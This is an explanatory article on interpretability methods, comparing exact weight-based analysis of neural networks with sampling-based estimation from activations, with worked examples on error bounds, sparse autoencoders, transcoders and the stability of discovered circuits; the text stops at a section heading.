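# Exact weight-level analysis of neural networks compared with sampling-based analysis of activations

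## What weights and activations can show, and how to state the claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and they differ from one input to the next. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and the computation of layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last layer's activations as the output. The weights are part of the functions f⁽ˡ⁾.

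Researchers can study a trained network by running it on some inputs and examining the activations and outputs, or by calculating with its weights without running it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a paper on models that link images with text, calls these approaches activation-based and weight-based interpretability, and notes that the former needs a large dataset to collect activations from.

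Both approaches study the same network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the weights as implementing an algorithm and the activations as what the algorithm transforms, step by step. On this description, the weights determine every activation on every input, including untested ones. But extracting that information from the weights of a large network can take an impractical amount of computation, and running the network shows only what happens on the inputs tested.

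### One question, answered both ways

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from a network about as small as a network can be. It takes one number x, doubles it, adds 1, and puts out zero if the result is negative:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The weights are 2 and 1. The activation in the middle is z = 2x + 1, and the output is max(0, z), a step called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For x = 0.2, the activation and the output are both 1.4. For x = −0.8, the activation is −0.6 and the output is 0.

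This network's average output is defined only for a given input distribution, which specifies the inputs to average over and how likely each one is. Suppose that every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely.

One way to answer is to run the network on random inputs. The inputs −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 give outputs 0, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.8, which average 1.15. Another four inputs, −0.9, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, give an average output of 0.8. These averages are sampling estimates, also called Monte Carlo estimates. They scatter around the true value because each uses only some of the possible inputs, and the difference between an estimate and the true value is the sampling error.

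The other way is to calculate the average from the weights. The output is zero for x below −½ and 2x + 1 above it, so the average is half the integral of 2x + 1 from −½ to 1, which is 9/8, or 1.125. This calculation runs no inputs through the network, but it still depends on the input distribution, which determines the factor of one half and the upper limit of the integral. With a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1) instead, the same two weights give an average of about 1.396. An average computed from weights is still an average over an input distribution, so "data-free" and "sample-free" mean only that nobody drew samples.

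A weight-based average needs the input distribution as a formula, which is a bigger limitation for real networks than for toy ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian inputs and lists distributions known only through examples as an open challenge. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so a weight-based average for an image classifier will usually be taken over something like random noise. Albarghouthi notes that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise whose classification nobody cares about.

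A trained network's error rate can be calculated from its weights if the network is tiny. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of very small trained networks, includes one with 10 weights that reads two numbers and has to point to the smaller. On Gaussian inputs it fails about once in 13,000 tries, so measuring the rate by running the network takes tens of thousands of tries. The researchers instead worked out from the weights that the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which part of the plane the input lies in. Over most of the plane, the comparison is right whatever the exact coefficients. It can go wrong in two wedges around the line x₀ = x₁, but there the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the boundary between the network's two answers runs almost along that line. Errors happen only in the sliver between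 the boundary and the line. The two-dimensional Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the sliver's share of a full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

The method already falls short on a network of 432 weights. ARC could explain several of the hidden units but could not estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

### Three results that people call exact

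Joshi and colleagues borrow two useful terms from statistics. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it. Much confusion about "exact" or "weight-based" results comes from mistaking one for the other, or either for a proved limit.

The true value is the estimand, which is 1.125 for the small network with evenly spread inputs. An exact analysis calculates this value from the weights, up to rounding. An exact value can also be found without analyzing the weights, by running the model on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Because this task has only 64⁴ possible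 inputs, about 17 million, they could run each model on all of them. The mean accuracy was 0.9992, with no sampling error.

Barring algebra mistakes, an exact value is correct for the question it was computed to answer, but it can mislead a reader who has a different question in mind, typically one about a different input distribution. The larger problem is that nobody can compute exact values for most networks. Wu and colleagues call exact computation of an average loss "typically intractable", and they used about 17 billion sampled runs to get the ground truth for scoring their own estimates.

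A mechanistic estimate is an approximate value deduced from the weights without running the network on samples. In the small network, z is spread evenly between −1 and 3, with mean 1 and variance 4/3. Treating z as a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives an average output of about 1.123, which is off by 0.002. A simpler estimate uses only the average input, x = 0, which gives an output of 1 and is off by 0.125. Both estimates are deduced from the weights, and neither calculation indicates how large its error is. ARC gives an even cruder example, in which a model must choose among 10 numbers and "10%" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any weights are examined.

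A mechanistic estimate can be too high or too low when the simplification behind it fails. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how its errors can differ from a sample's. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network on n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs checked. A sampler reports an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should report 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly 0, because it counts the hundred checked inputs and has found no structural reason to extend the pattern to the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is badly wrong until someone supplies that reason. Theorems can limit the error, but they need close reading. The guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove is for the error averaged over wide networks with random weights, so it gives no error bar for a particular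 trained network.

A certified bound is a proven limit. If x lies between −1 and 1, then z lies between −1 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3 for every such input. The average output therefore lies between 0 and 3 under any distribution on that interval, which is true but too loose to be much use, as is usually the problem with unhelpful bounds. Gross and colleagues computed lower bounds on the accuracy of their 151 models from the weights, using proofs that required different amounts of compute. A proof that required fairly little compute gave an average bound of 0.953, one that required less gave 0.702, and some gave only 0.0000034. All of these bounds are correct, but the models are right more than 99.9% of the time, so reading 0.702 as the accuracy would greatly understate it.

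A certified bound with a valid proof can be false for the system in use only if the proof is about a different system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that current proofs concern an idealised network with perfect arithmetic, and that the rounded arithmetic of a real computer can produce outputs outside the proved limits.

### Five kinds of claim

Which of these results someone needs depends on what they want to claim. One classifier can illustrate all the cases. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with a bilinear layer (one that multiplies two linear functions of its input) to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to the corner of a tenth of the training images and labelling those images 9. The classifier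 learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test photographs stayed at 81%. In the table below, only the 81% figure is a finding, and the other examples are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the claim has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Average | On clean house-number photographs like those in the test set, the classifier gives the right digit 81% of the time. | The input distribution |
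| Rare output | On such photographs, it reads a legible 1 as a 9 less than once in a million times. | The input distribution and the event |
| Every input in a region | No change of 0.1 or less to each pixel of this one photograph alters the digit. | The set of inputs |
| Equivalence | A compressed copy gives the same digit as the original for every image. | The set of inputs and the sense of "same" |
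| Mechanism | The classifier answers 9 to stamped images because of these twelve hidden units. | The behaviour, the components and the test |

A claim about an average is supported if it matches the exact computed value, if a large enough random sample from the stated distribution gives a value close to it, or if a certified bound on the average is tight enough. A mechanistic estimate supports the claim only as far as there is independent reason to trust its error. A reliable value for the same distribution refutes the claim if it is clearly different. One misread photograph does not refute it, because the claimed 81% already allows for many such errors. The backdoor does not refute it either. The classifier is useless on stamped images, but the claim is about clean ones, and an average gives little information about performance outside its own distribution.

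The probability of a rare output is also an average, of a quantity that is 1 when the output occurs and 0 when it doesn't, but it needs separate treatment because many runs may never produce the output. If its true rate were one in ten thousand, there would still be about a 90% chance of not seeing it in a thousand runs. Establishing a rate below one in a million takes well over a million runs, or a sound argument from the network's structure. ARC gives the example of a catastrophic output that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to check by sampling. But if they always occur together, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Seeing the output too often refutes a claim that it is rare, and even one occurrence in the first thousand runs is reason to doubt a claimed rate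 of one in a million.

Claims about every input in a region need no input distribution, because their truth doesn't depend on how likely each input is. Albarghouthi gives them the general form "for any input x that satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Establishing such a claim requires a proof that covers the whole set, which programs called verifiers are built to produce, or a check of every member if the set is small enough. Random testing can refute the claim by finding one counterexample, but it can hardly ever prove it. For example, the claim that the little network never exceeds 2.998 for x between −1 and 1 is false, since x = 1 gives 3. But only inputs above 0.999 reveal this, and a hundred random draws will miss all of them about 95% of the time.

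A claim that doesn't rely on an input distribution holds only for the region of inputs it specifies. For example, a proof about brightness changes of 0.1 per pixel does not cover an image with a black diamond stamped on a pale wall, and it does not show whether such an image will ever occur.

A claim that two networks are equivalent is also a claim about every input. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) distinguishes strict equality of outputs from looser relations, such as equality within a tolerance, and turns each check into a search for an input on which the networks break the chosen relation. Finding such an input refutes the claim, and proving that none exists establishes it. Comparing the weights number by number can't replace this search, because different weights can define the same function. For example, max(0, 2x + 1) and 2 × max(0, x + ½) are equal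 for every x.

Agreement on a sample is weak evidence that two networks compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found that comparing outputs on clean photographs barely separated the versions of their classifier saved before the backdoor was introduced from those saved after it. Their own measure, tensor similarity, is computed from the weights alone. It covers a class of networks whose outputs are polynomials in the input, and it equals 1 exactly when the two functions are the same up to a positive factor, which cannot change which digit scores highest. A score below 1, such as 0.9, is again an average, because the formula weighs disagreements by their size over Gaussian inputs, which look nothing like house numbers. Albarghouthi would also question requiring full equivalence, since it demands agreement on all the noise images too, and proposes requiring agreement on slight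 variations of a chosen set of images instead.

Mechanism claims are harder to pin down than the other four because two networks can produce identical outputs in different ways. The two formulas above, for example, give the same outputs, but one doubles before the cut-off at zero and the other doubles after it. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Joshi and colleagues sort the tests by the claims they justify. If the twelve units are active whenever the diamond is present, we can say that their activations reveal the diamond. If switching them off stops the classifier from answering 9, we can say that switching them off has this effect on the images tested. Neither result shows that these units are *the* mechanism or that the finding carries over to other images.

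If switching off the components a claim names changes nothing, that is evidence against the claim as stated. A rival explanation that passes the same tests also counts against it, though less obviously. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every subset of its components that might produce the behaviour. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and each circuit had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. In a larger classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Full access to the weights was not enough to single one out. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation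 Multiplicity*, reports a similar problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The same behaviour appears to come mainly from early layers or mainly from late ones, depending on which defensible settings the analyst picks.

We can still say that a circuit is *sufficient* for a behaviour, since a rival circuit does not contradict that. Calling it "the mechanism" requires more evidence, because "the" implies that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask authors to name the quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed, and the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence.

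## Estimating a property from sampled inputs

Suppose we want to estimate the failure rate of the house-number classifier on clean photographs. We first choose the input distribution, here photographs collected the way the test set was. We draw N of them independently, run the network on each, and record 1 if it gets the digit wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average of these numbers is the estimate, so 1,900 errors in 10,000 photographs give 0.19. We can average anything else a run produces in the same way, for example to estimate a hidden unit's mean activation or how often that activation is above zero.

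The last step is to add an error bar. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note that papers on circuits seldom include one, although the statistics are simple.

### The size of the sampling error

Call the recorded numbers Y₁ to Y_N, and suppose that each has true mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variances of independent numbers add up, so the sum has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

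standard error = σ/√N

For the small network max(0, 2x + 1) with evenly spread inputs, σ is about 0.99. The standard error is therefore about 0.5 with four inputs, which explains why the two four-input estimates, 1.15 and 0.8, differ. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 0.01.

Usually σ is unknown and we estimate it from the same sample. For a failure rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.39 for the classifier, so 10,000 photographs give a standard error of 0.0039. In large samples the average roughly follows a bell curve, so 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval, here 0.182 to 0.198. If we repeated the measurement many times with fresh photographs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

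This approximation can fail badly when failures are rare. A sample without any failures has an estimated σ of zero, so the interval has zero width, which is absurd. Hoeffding's inequality needs no bell curve. If the recorded numbers are independent and always lie between a and b, then for any tolerance t

P(|estimate − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²/(b − a)²)

A failure indicator lies between 0 and 1, so b − a = 1. For the estimate to be within 0.01 of the true rate with 95% confidence, 2 exp(−2N × 0.0001) must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 inputs. The bell-curve approximation gives 9,604 in the worst case, p = ½, and about 5,900 for a rate near 0.19. The larger sample guarantees the 95% confidence whatever the true rate is.

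The inequality requires a range known in advance. The small network's output ranges from 0 to 3, so (b − a)² is 9 and the number of inputs required rises to about 166,000. Many hidden units have no known upper limit. For those, we can measure the fraction of inputs on which the activation exceeds a threshold, which again lies between 0 and 1.

Researchers often want to measure many features at once, where a feature is a pattern in the activations that they treat as one unit of meaning. With m features, the chance that at least one estimate is off by t or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2m exp(−2Nt²). This union bound holds even if the features are strongly correlated. For a million features, N becomes ln(40,000,000)/0.0002, or about 87,500.

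| Tolerance (95% confidence) | Inputs for one rate | Inputs for a million rates at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 876 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 87,522 |
| 0.001 | about 1.84 million | about 8.75 million |

Estimating a million times as many features takes less than five times as many inputs, because the number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm. But improving precision tenfold takes a hundred times as many inputs.

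The tolerance of 0.01 is absolute, so it is useless for a feature that is active on one input in 10,000, where an estimate of zero would already be within tolerance. The analyst also has to choose the features before drawing the sample, because someone who looks through a sample for an interesting feature and then measures it on the same sample will tend to overestimate how interesting it is.

Language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and tokens from the same document are not independent because they resemble each other. If the activations on any two tokens from the same 1,000-token document have a correlation of 0.01, a million tokens give only as much precision as about 91,000 independent ones.

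### What it costs

These formulas do not include the number of weights, so a network with ten weights and one with a trillion both need 18,445 inputs for the same guarantee about a failure rate. Size can affect σ, since a larger network's outputs may vary more or less, but for a failure rate σ can never exceed ½.

The computation needed for each forward pass, meaning one run from input to output, grows with the size of the network. In a standard dense network, a pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Running 18,445 texts of 1,000 tokens through a model with a billion weights therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern graphics processor can do in minutes. A single pass gives the activations of every unit, so a million features can be measured without a separate run for each.

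Interventions take more computation. To measure how much one connection matters, a researcher can replace the value it carries with the value from an altered input, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. According to Méloux and colleagues, doing this exactly takes two passes per connection per input. With 30,000 connections and 1,000 inputs, that is 60 million passes. Most researchers use faster approximations, which add their own errors, and the circuits they find can change when they sample new inputs.

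The big advantage of sampling is that it requires little. The derivation of the standard error does not involve layers, activation functions or polynomials, so sampling works for any architecture that runs. Sampling also does not require a formula for the input distribution, since a representative collection of photographs or conversations is enough. The estimate comes with a measure of its sampling error.

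### Sampling from the wrong distribution

Taking more samples does not correct for drawing them from a different distribution than the one in the claim. A million evenly spread inputs to the small network give a standard error of only 0.001, but the estimate is about 270 standard errors away from the average for Gaussian inputs, and this discrepancy cannot be detected from the sample alone.

If we know what fraction of inputs the sample misses, we can bound the resulting error in a failure rate. Suppose a fraction ε of the inputs in actual use are of a kind absent from the sample, and the rest match it. If the network fails at rate p on the sampled kind and r on the missing kind, its true failure rate is (1 − ε)p + εr. This differs from p by ε|r − p|, which is at most ε. Missing 1% of the inputs can therefore shift the result by up to 0.01, as much as the entire tolerance that required 18,445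 inputs. Because the sample contains none of the missing inputs, ε has to come from knowledge of how people will use the system.

### Labels based on the strongest activations

To find out what a hidden unit responds to, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be. They ran BERT, an early language model, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, question-answering passages from Wikipedia, other Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each unit they studied in the last layer, they read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly.

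On the Quora data, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and cases. Each interpretation would have looked convincing without the other two datasets.

Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. For 25 units, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They also judged sets for 33 random directions, each a random weighted mix of the units, though there is no reason to expect such directions to mean anything. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

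BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and the four collections occupy separate regions of activation space. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction therefore form a cluster of similar sentences, and this cluster is different for each collection. A larger sample of Quora questions would still have missed the clusters from the other three collections. The results also depended on the annotators, since the most generous found almost three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

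BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rises. In each of four datasets, this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, but only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

Researchers have since moved from single units to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Language models now write most of the labels by summarising a feature's top examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that millions of features have been labelled this way.

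Relying on top examples causes a problem even when the dataset is right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets. The top examples are the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" fits all three, but so does "animal", and only the other pictures show that "animal" is too broad. Checking a label against top examples measures the share of the unit's activations that the label covers, but ignores inputs that fit the label and leave the unit inactive.

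Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test for scoring methods. They took the correct label for a unit, attached it to random further inputs until it covered twice as many, and checked whether the score fell. When the score was computed on top examples, it fell for 0% of units. Of 18 scoring methods, five passed both this test and the opposite one, which removes half of the correct labels. A common compromise draws half of the test inputs from the top activations and half at random. With that sample, a correlation score fell for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% when the same score was computed on a uniform sample. However, a feature that is active on one input in 10,000 will appear only about once in a uniform sample of 10,000 inputs.

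*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that was wrongly labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

A recent experiment with SAEs parallels the result for random directions in BERT. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values and the rest trained scored 0.87 on an automated test of their labels, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A high labelling score is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own features. Training does have some benefit, since the fully trained SAEs did clearly better on a test based on interventions in a known circuit.

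### Features that depend on the training data

An SAE is itself an estimate from a sample. In its standard form, it takes a vector of activations h and computes feature activations z = ReLU(Wh + b), then a reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over sampled activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, penalises using many features at once. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Since the objective is an average over an input distribution, another distribution can have another best dictionary.

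*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. The post tests how well each SAE can express the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to express this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

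The problem was barely visible in the usual quality measures. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE 81%. The researchers guess that harmful requests are so rare in web text that devoting one of the SAE's 32,768 features to them would improve it little. They trained only one SAE per dataset on one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

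The amount of data also matters, though less for reconstructing activations than for finding the same individual features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. A feature counted as shared if the directions for reading and writing it both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of its best match in the reference. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Looser matches could be meaningless, such as one that paired a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

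More data alone cannot settle which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Sampling error cannot explain this, because the runs used the same data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that features converge as data grows if, among other conditions, the objective has a single best set of features and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that at least one of these two conditions fails in practice.

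How much this matters depends on which features change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features matter little individually and lie in regions of the activation space that do recur, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A claim about such a region may therefore hold across seeds even if a claim about a single feature in it does not.

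Features found on one dataset can also fail to transfer to others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) searched SAEs for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some features found on one dataset worked on others, but many did not, and a search on a second dataset found different features. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) argued for deriving features from the weights instead, citing such doubts about data dependence and unfamiliar inputs.

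### Replacement models that compute differently

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can study the transcoder's sparse features in place of the original layer. But a transcoder can predict the right outputs while computing them differently from the original layer.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example in which the right answer is known. The layer to be explained takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, which two ReLU units per coordinate do exactly:

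|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder then also learned a feature of the form p × ReLU(λp·x − b), which responds to p and outputs p. The original layer has no such feature and processes p like any other input.

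The transcoder memorises p because of the penalty on active features. Reproducing p with the correct units takes three active features, while the memorised version takes one, so memorising p lowers the training loss if p appears often enough in the data. In Olah's experiments, the effect depended on the product of the repetition rate and the penalty's strength. Ten times as much data from the same mixture would not change this, because 5% of it would still be copies of p.

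A test of outputs on that mixture can miss the difference, but slight changes to p reveal it. When the second coordinate rises a little, the original layer raises only the second output, while the memorised feature raises the first three together. The Jacobian lists how fast each output changes with each input, and Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The memorised feature then disappeared, although some of the remaining features stayed slightly distorted.

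Olah presents this as a preliminary note and expects complications in real models. A layer that packs several features into shared units has a blurred Jacobian, which a good explanation perhaps shouldn't match exactly. There is also some reason for optimism, because each transcoder has to reproduce the true output of its own layer. This leaves it less room to use a different method than if it only had to match the network's final answer.

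Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the network's actual computation, because a feature read at one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tested them on a toy network of logical operations whose computation was known. The transcoder could replace the network's multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

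We don't know the true computation of a large language model, but we can check how well the replacement reproduces the original's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that a cross-layer replacement can match the original exactly on one chosen prompt because researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add a correction for the remaining error at each layer. When transcoder reconstructions replace the activations completely, the model's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about half of the prompts from the Pile, a large text collection. An exact match on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the transcoder's features could produce the behaviour without the corrections.

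## Checking whether a circuit found from samples is stable

A circuit consists of the network's own components, so it avoids the main weakness of a transcoder, which can produce the right output by a different computation. But researchers choose a circuit's components by measuring effects on sampled inputs, and a second sample can lead them to a different circuit.

### From paired prompts to a circuit

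In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. An edge connects two components if the later one can read the earlier one's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a circuit is a subset of these edges.

The search for a circuit starts with a narrow task and pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), a clean prompt such as "Ann and Tom went to the park. Ann gave a ball to" should continue with "Tom". The corrupted prompt has another name in place of the second "Ann", so "Tom" is no longer the clear continuation. The analyst also needs a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Tom" minus its score for "Ann".

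Activation patching then measures how much one part of the network matters. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs. The first uses the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one, and both store their activations. The third repeats the clean run with one activation replaced by its corrupted value. If M falls from 3 to 2.4, the effect is 0.6. To measure a single edge, the analyst makes the replacement only where one particular later component reads the value:

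effect of edge e = M(clean run) − M(clean run with e carrying its corrupted value)

Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) uses such replacements directly. The implementation in the software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) removes an edge if the task result stays within a set tolerance without it, and keeps the other edges.

To avoid the cost of exact patching, most researchers estimate the effects from gradients, the rates at which M changes as each activation changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at the clean input:

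EAP score = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂M/∂a

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by summing products, one for each number the edge carries. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP needs just two forward passes and one backward pass to score all edges.

The formula assumes M is linear in the activation, which can make its estimate badly wrong. Suppose M = max(0, a), where the activation a is 1 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. The gradient at a = 1 is 1 and the activations differ by 4, so EAP estimates an effect of 4.

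EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and averages the gradient over them. If a rises steadily from −3 to 1, the gradient is 0 for three quarters of the way and 1 for the rest. The average is ¼, so the score is ¼ × 4 = 1, which is correct.

The analyst averages each edge's scores over all the prompt pairs and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. Méloux and colleagues start with the top 30 edges and add more until the selection connects the input to the output.

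### How small errors change the selection

Suppose six edges have the invented effects below, and we keep every edge with an average of at least 0.20.

| Edge | True average | Average in sample 1 | Average in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.61 (kept) | 0.59 (kept) |
| B | 0.40 | 0.39 (kept) | 0.41 (kept) |
| C | 0.21 | 0.22 (kept) | 0.19 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 (kept) |
| E | 0.19 | 0.21 (kept) | 0.18 |
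| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

No average differs by more than 0.03 between the samples, yet the circuits share only edges A and B. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one circuit. Here it is 2/5, or 0.4. The true averages would give a circuit of A, B, C and D, which neither sample gives.

Errors of this size are normal. If edge C's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, its average over 25 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. For the true average of 0.21 to be two standard errors above the threshold of 0.20, the standard error must fall to 0.005, which takes 400 prompts.

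A standard deviation of half the mean is realistic. Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and for EAP scores it often exceeded the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.2, edge C would need 1,600 prompts. Even that many prompts would not correct an approximation that is wrong on average, as EAP is in the example with max(0, a).

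### Overlap between resampled circuits

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how this noise affects whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 when they generated new datasets instead and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap exceeds 0.8.

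The bootstrap gave the lowest overlap, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives rewording better than individual edges survive resampling, but a newly generated dataset has sampling error too. Bootstrap averages scatter around the original sample's average about as widely as the averages of new samples scatter around the true one, so with datasets of equal size, bootstrapping and generating new data should give similar overlaps. The paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, but this doesn't explain the gap, because on the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments report, the overlap averages 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two.

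The circuits' errors suggest that the experiments differed in some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. Redrawing prompts from the same dataset should not quadruple the error. Perhaps the original and generated datasets differed in size or wording. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts has not captured the behaviour, so its instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that have captured it.

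Overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how many edges the circuits have. On IOI, the settings tried on the instruction-tuned Llama gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge share six of their eight distinct edges, so their overlap is 0.75, below 0.8. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement had only one edge, and its overlap of 1.00 raises the overall average.

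Sampling error seems to cause part of the instability. In vision transformers, which process images, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns a discovery method on copies of a fixed dataset with random examples deleted, and labels each component as in, out or undecided according to how consistently the runs include it. The "in" and "out" labels provably stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This guarantee does not protect against a dataset in which all the prompts have the same unusual wording.

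### Prompts that use different circuits

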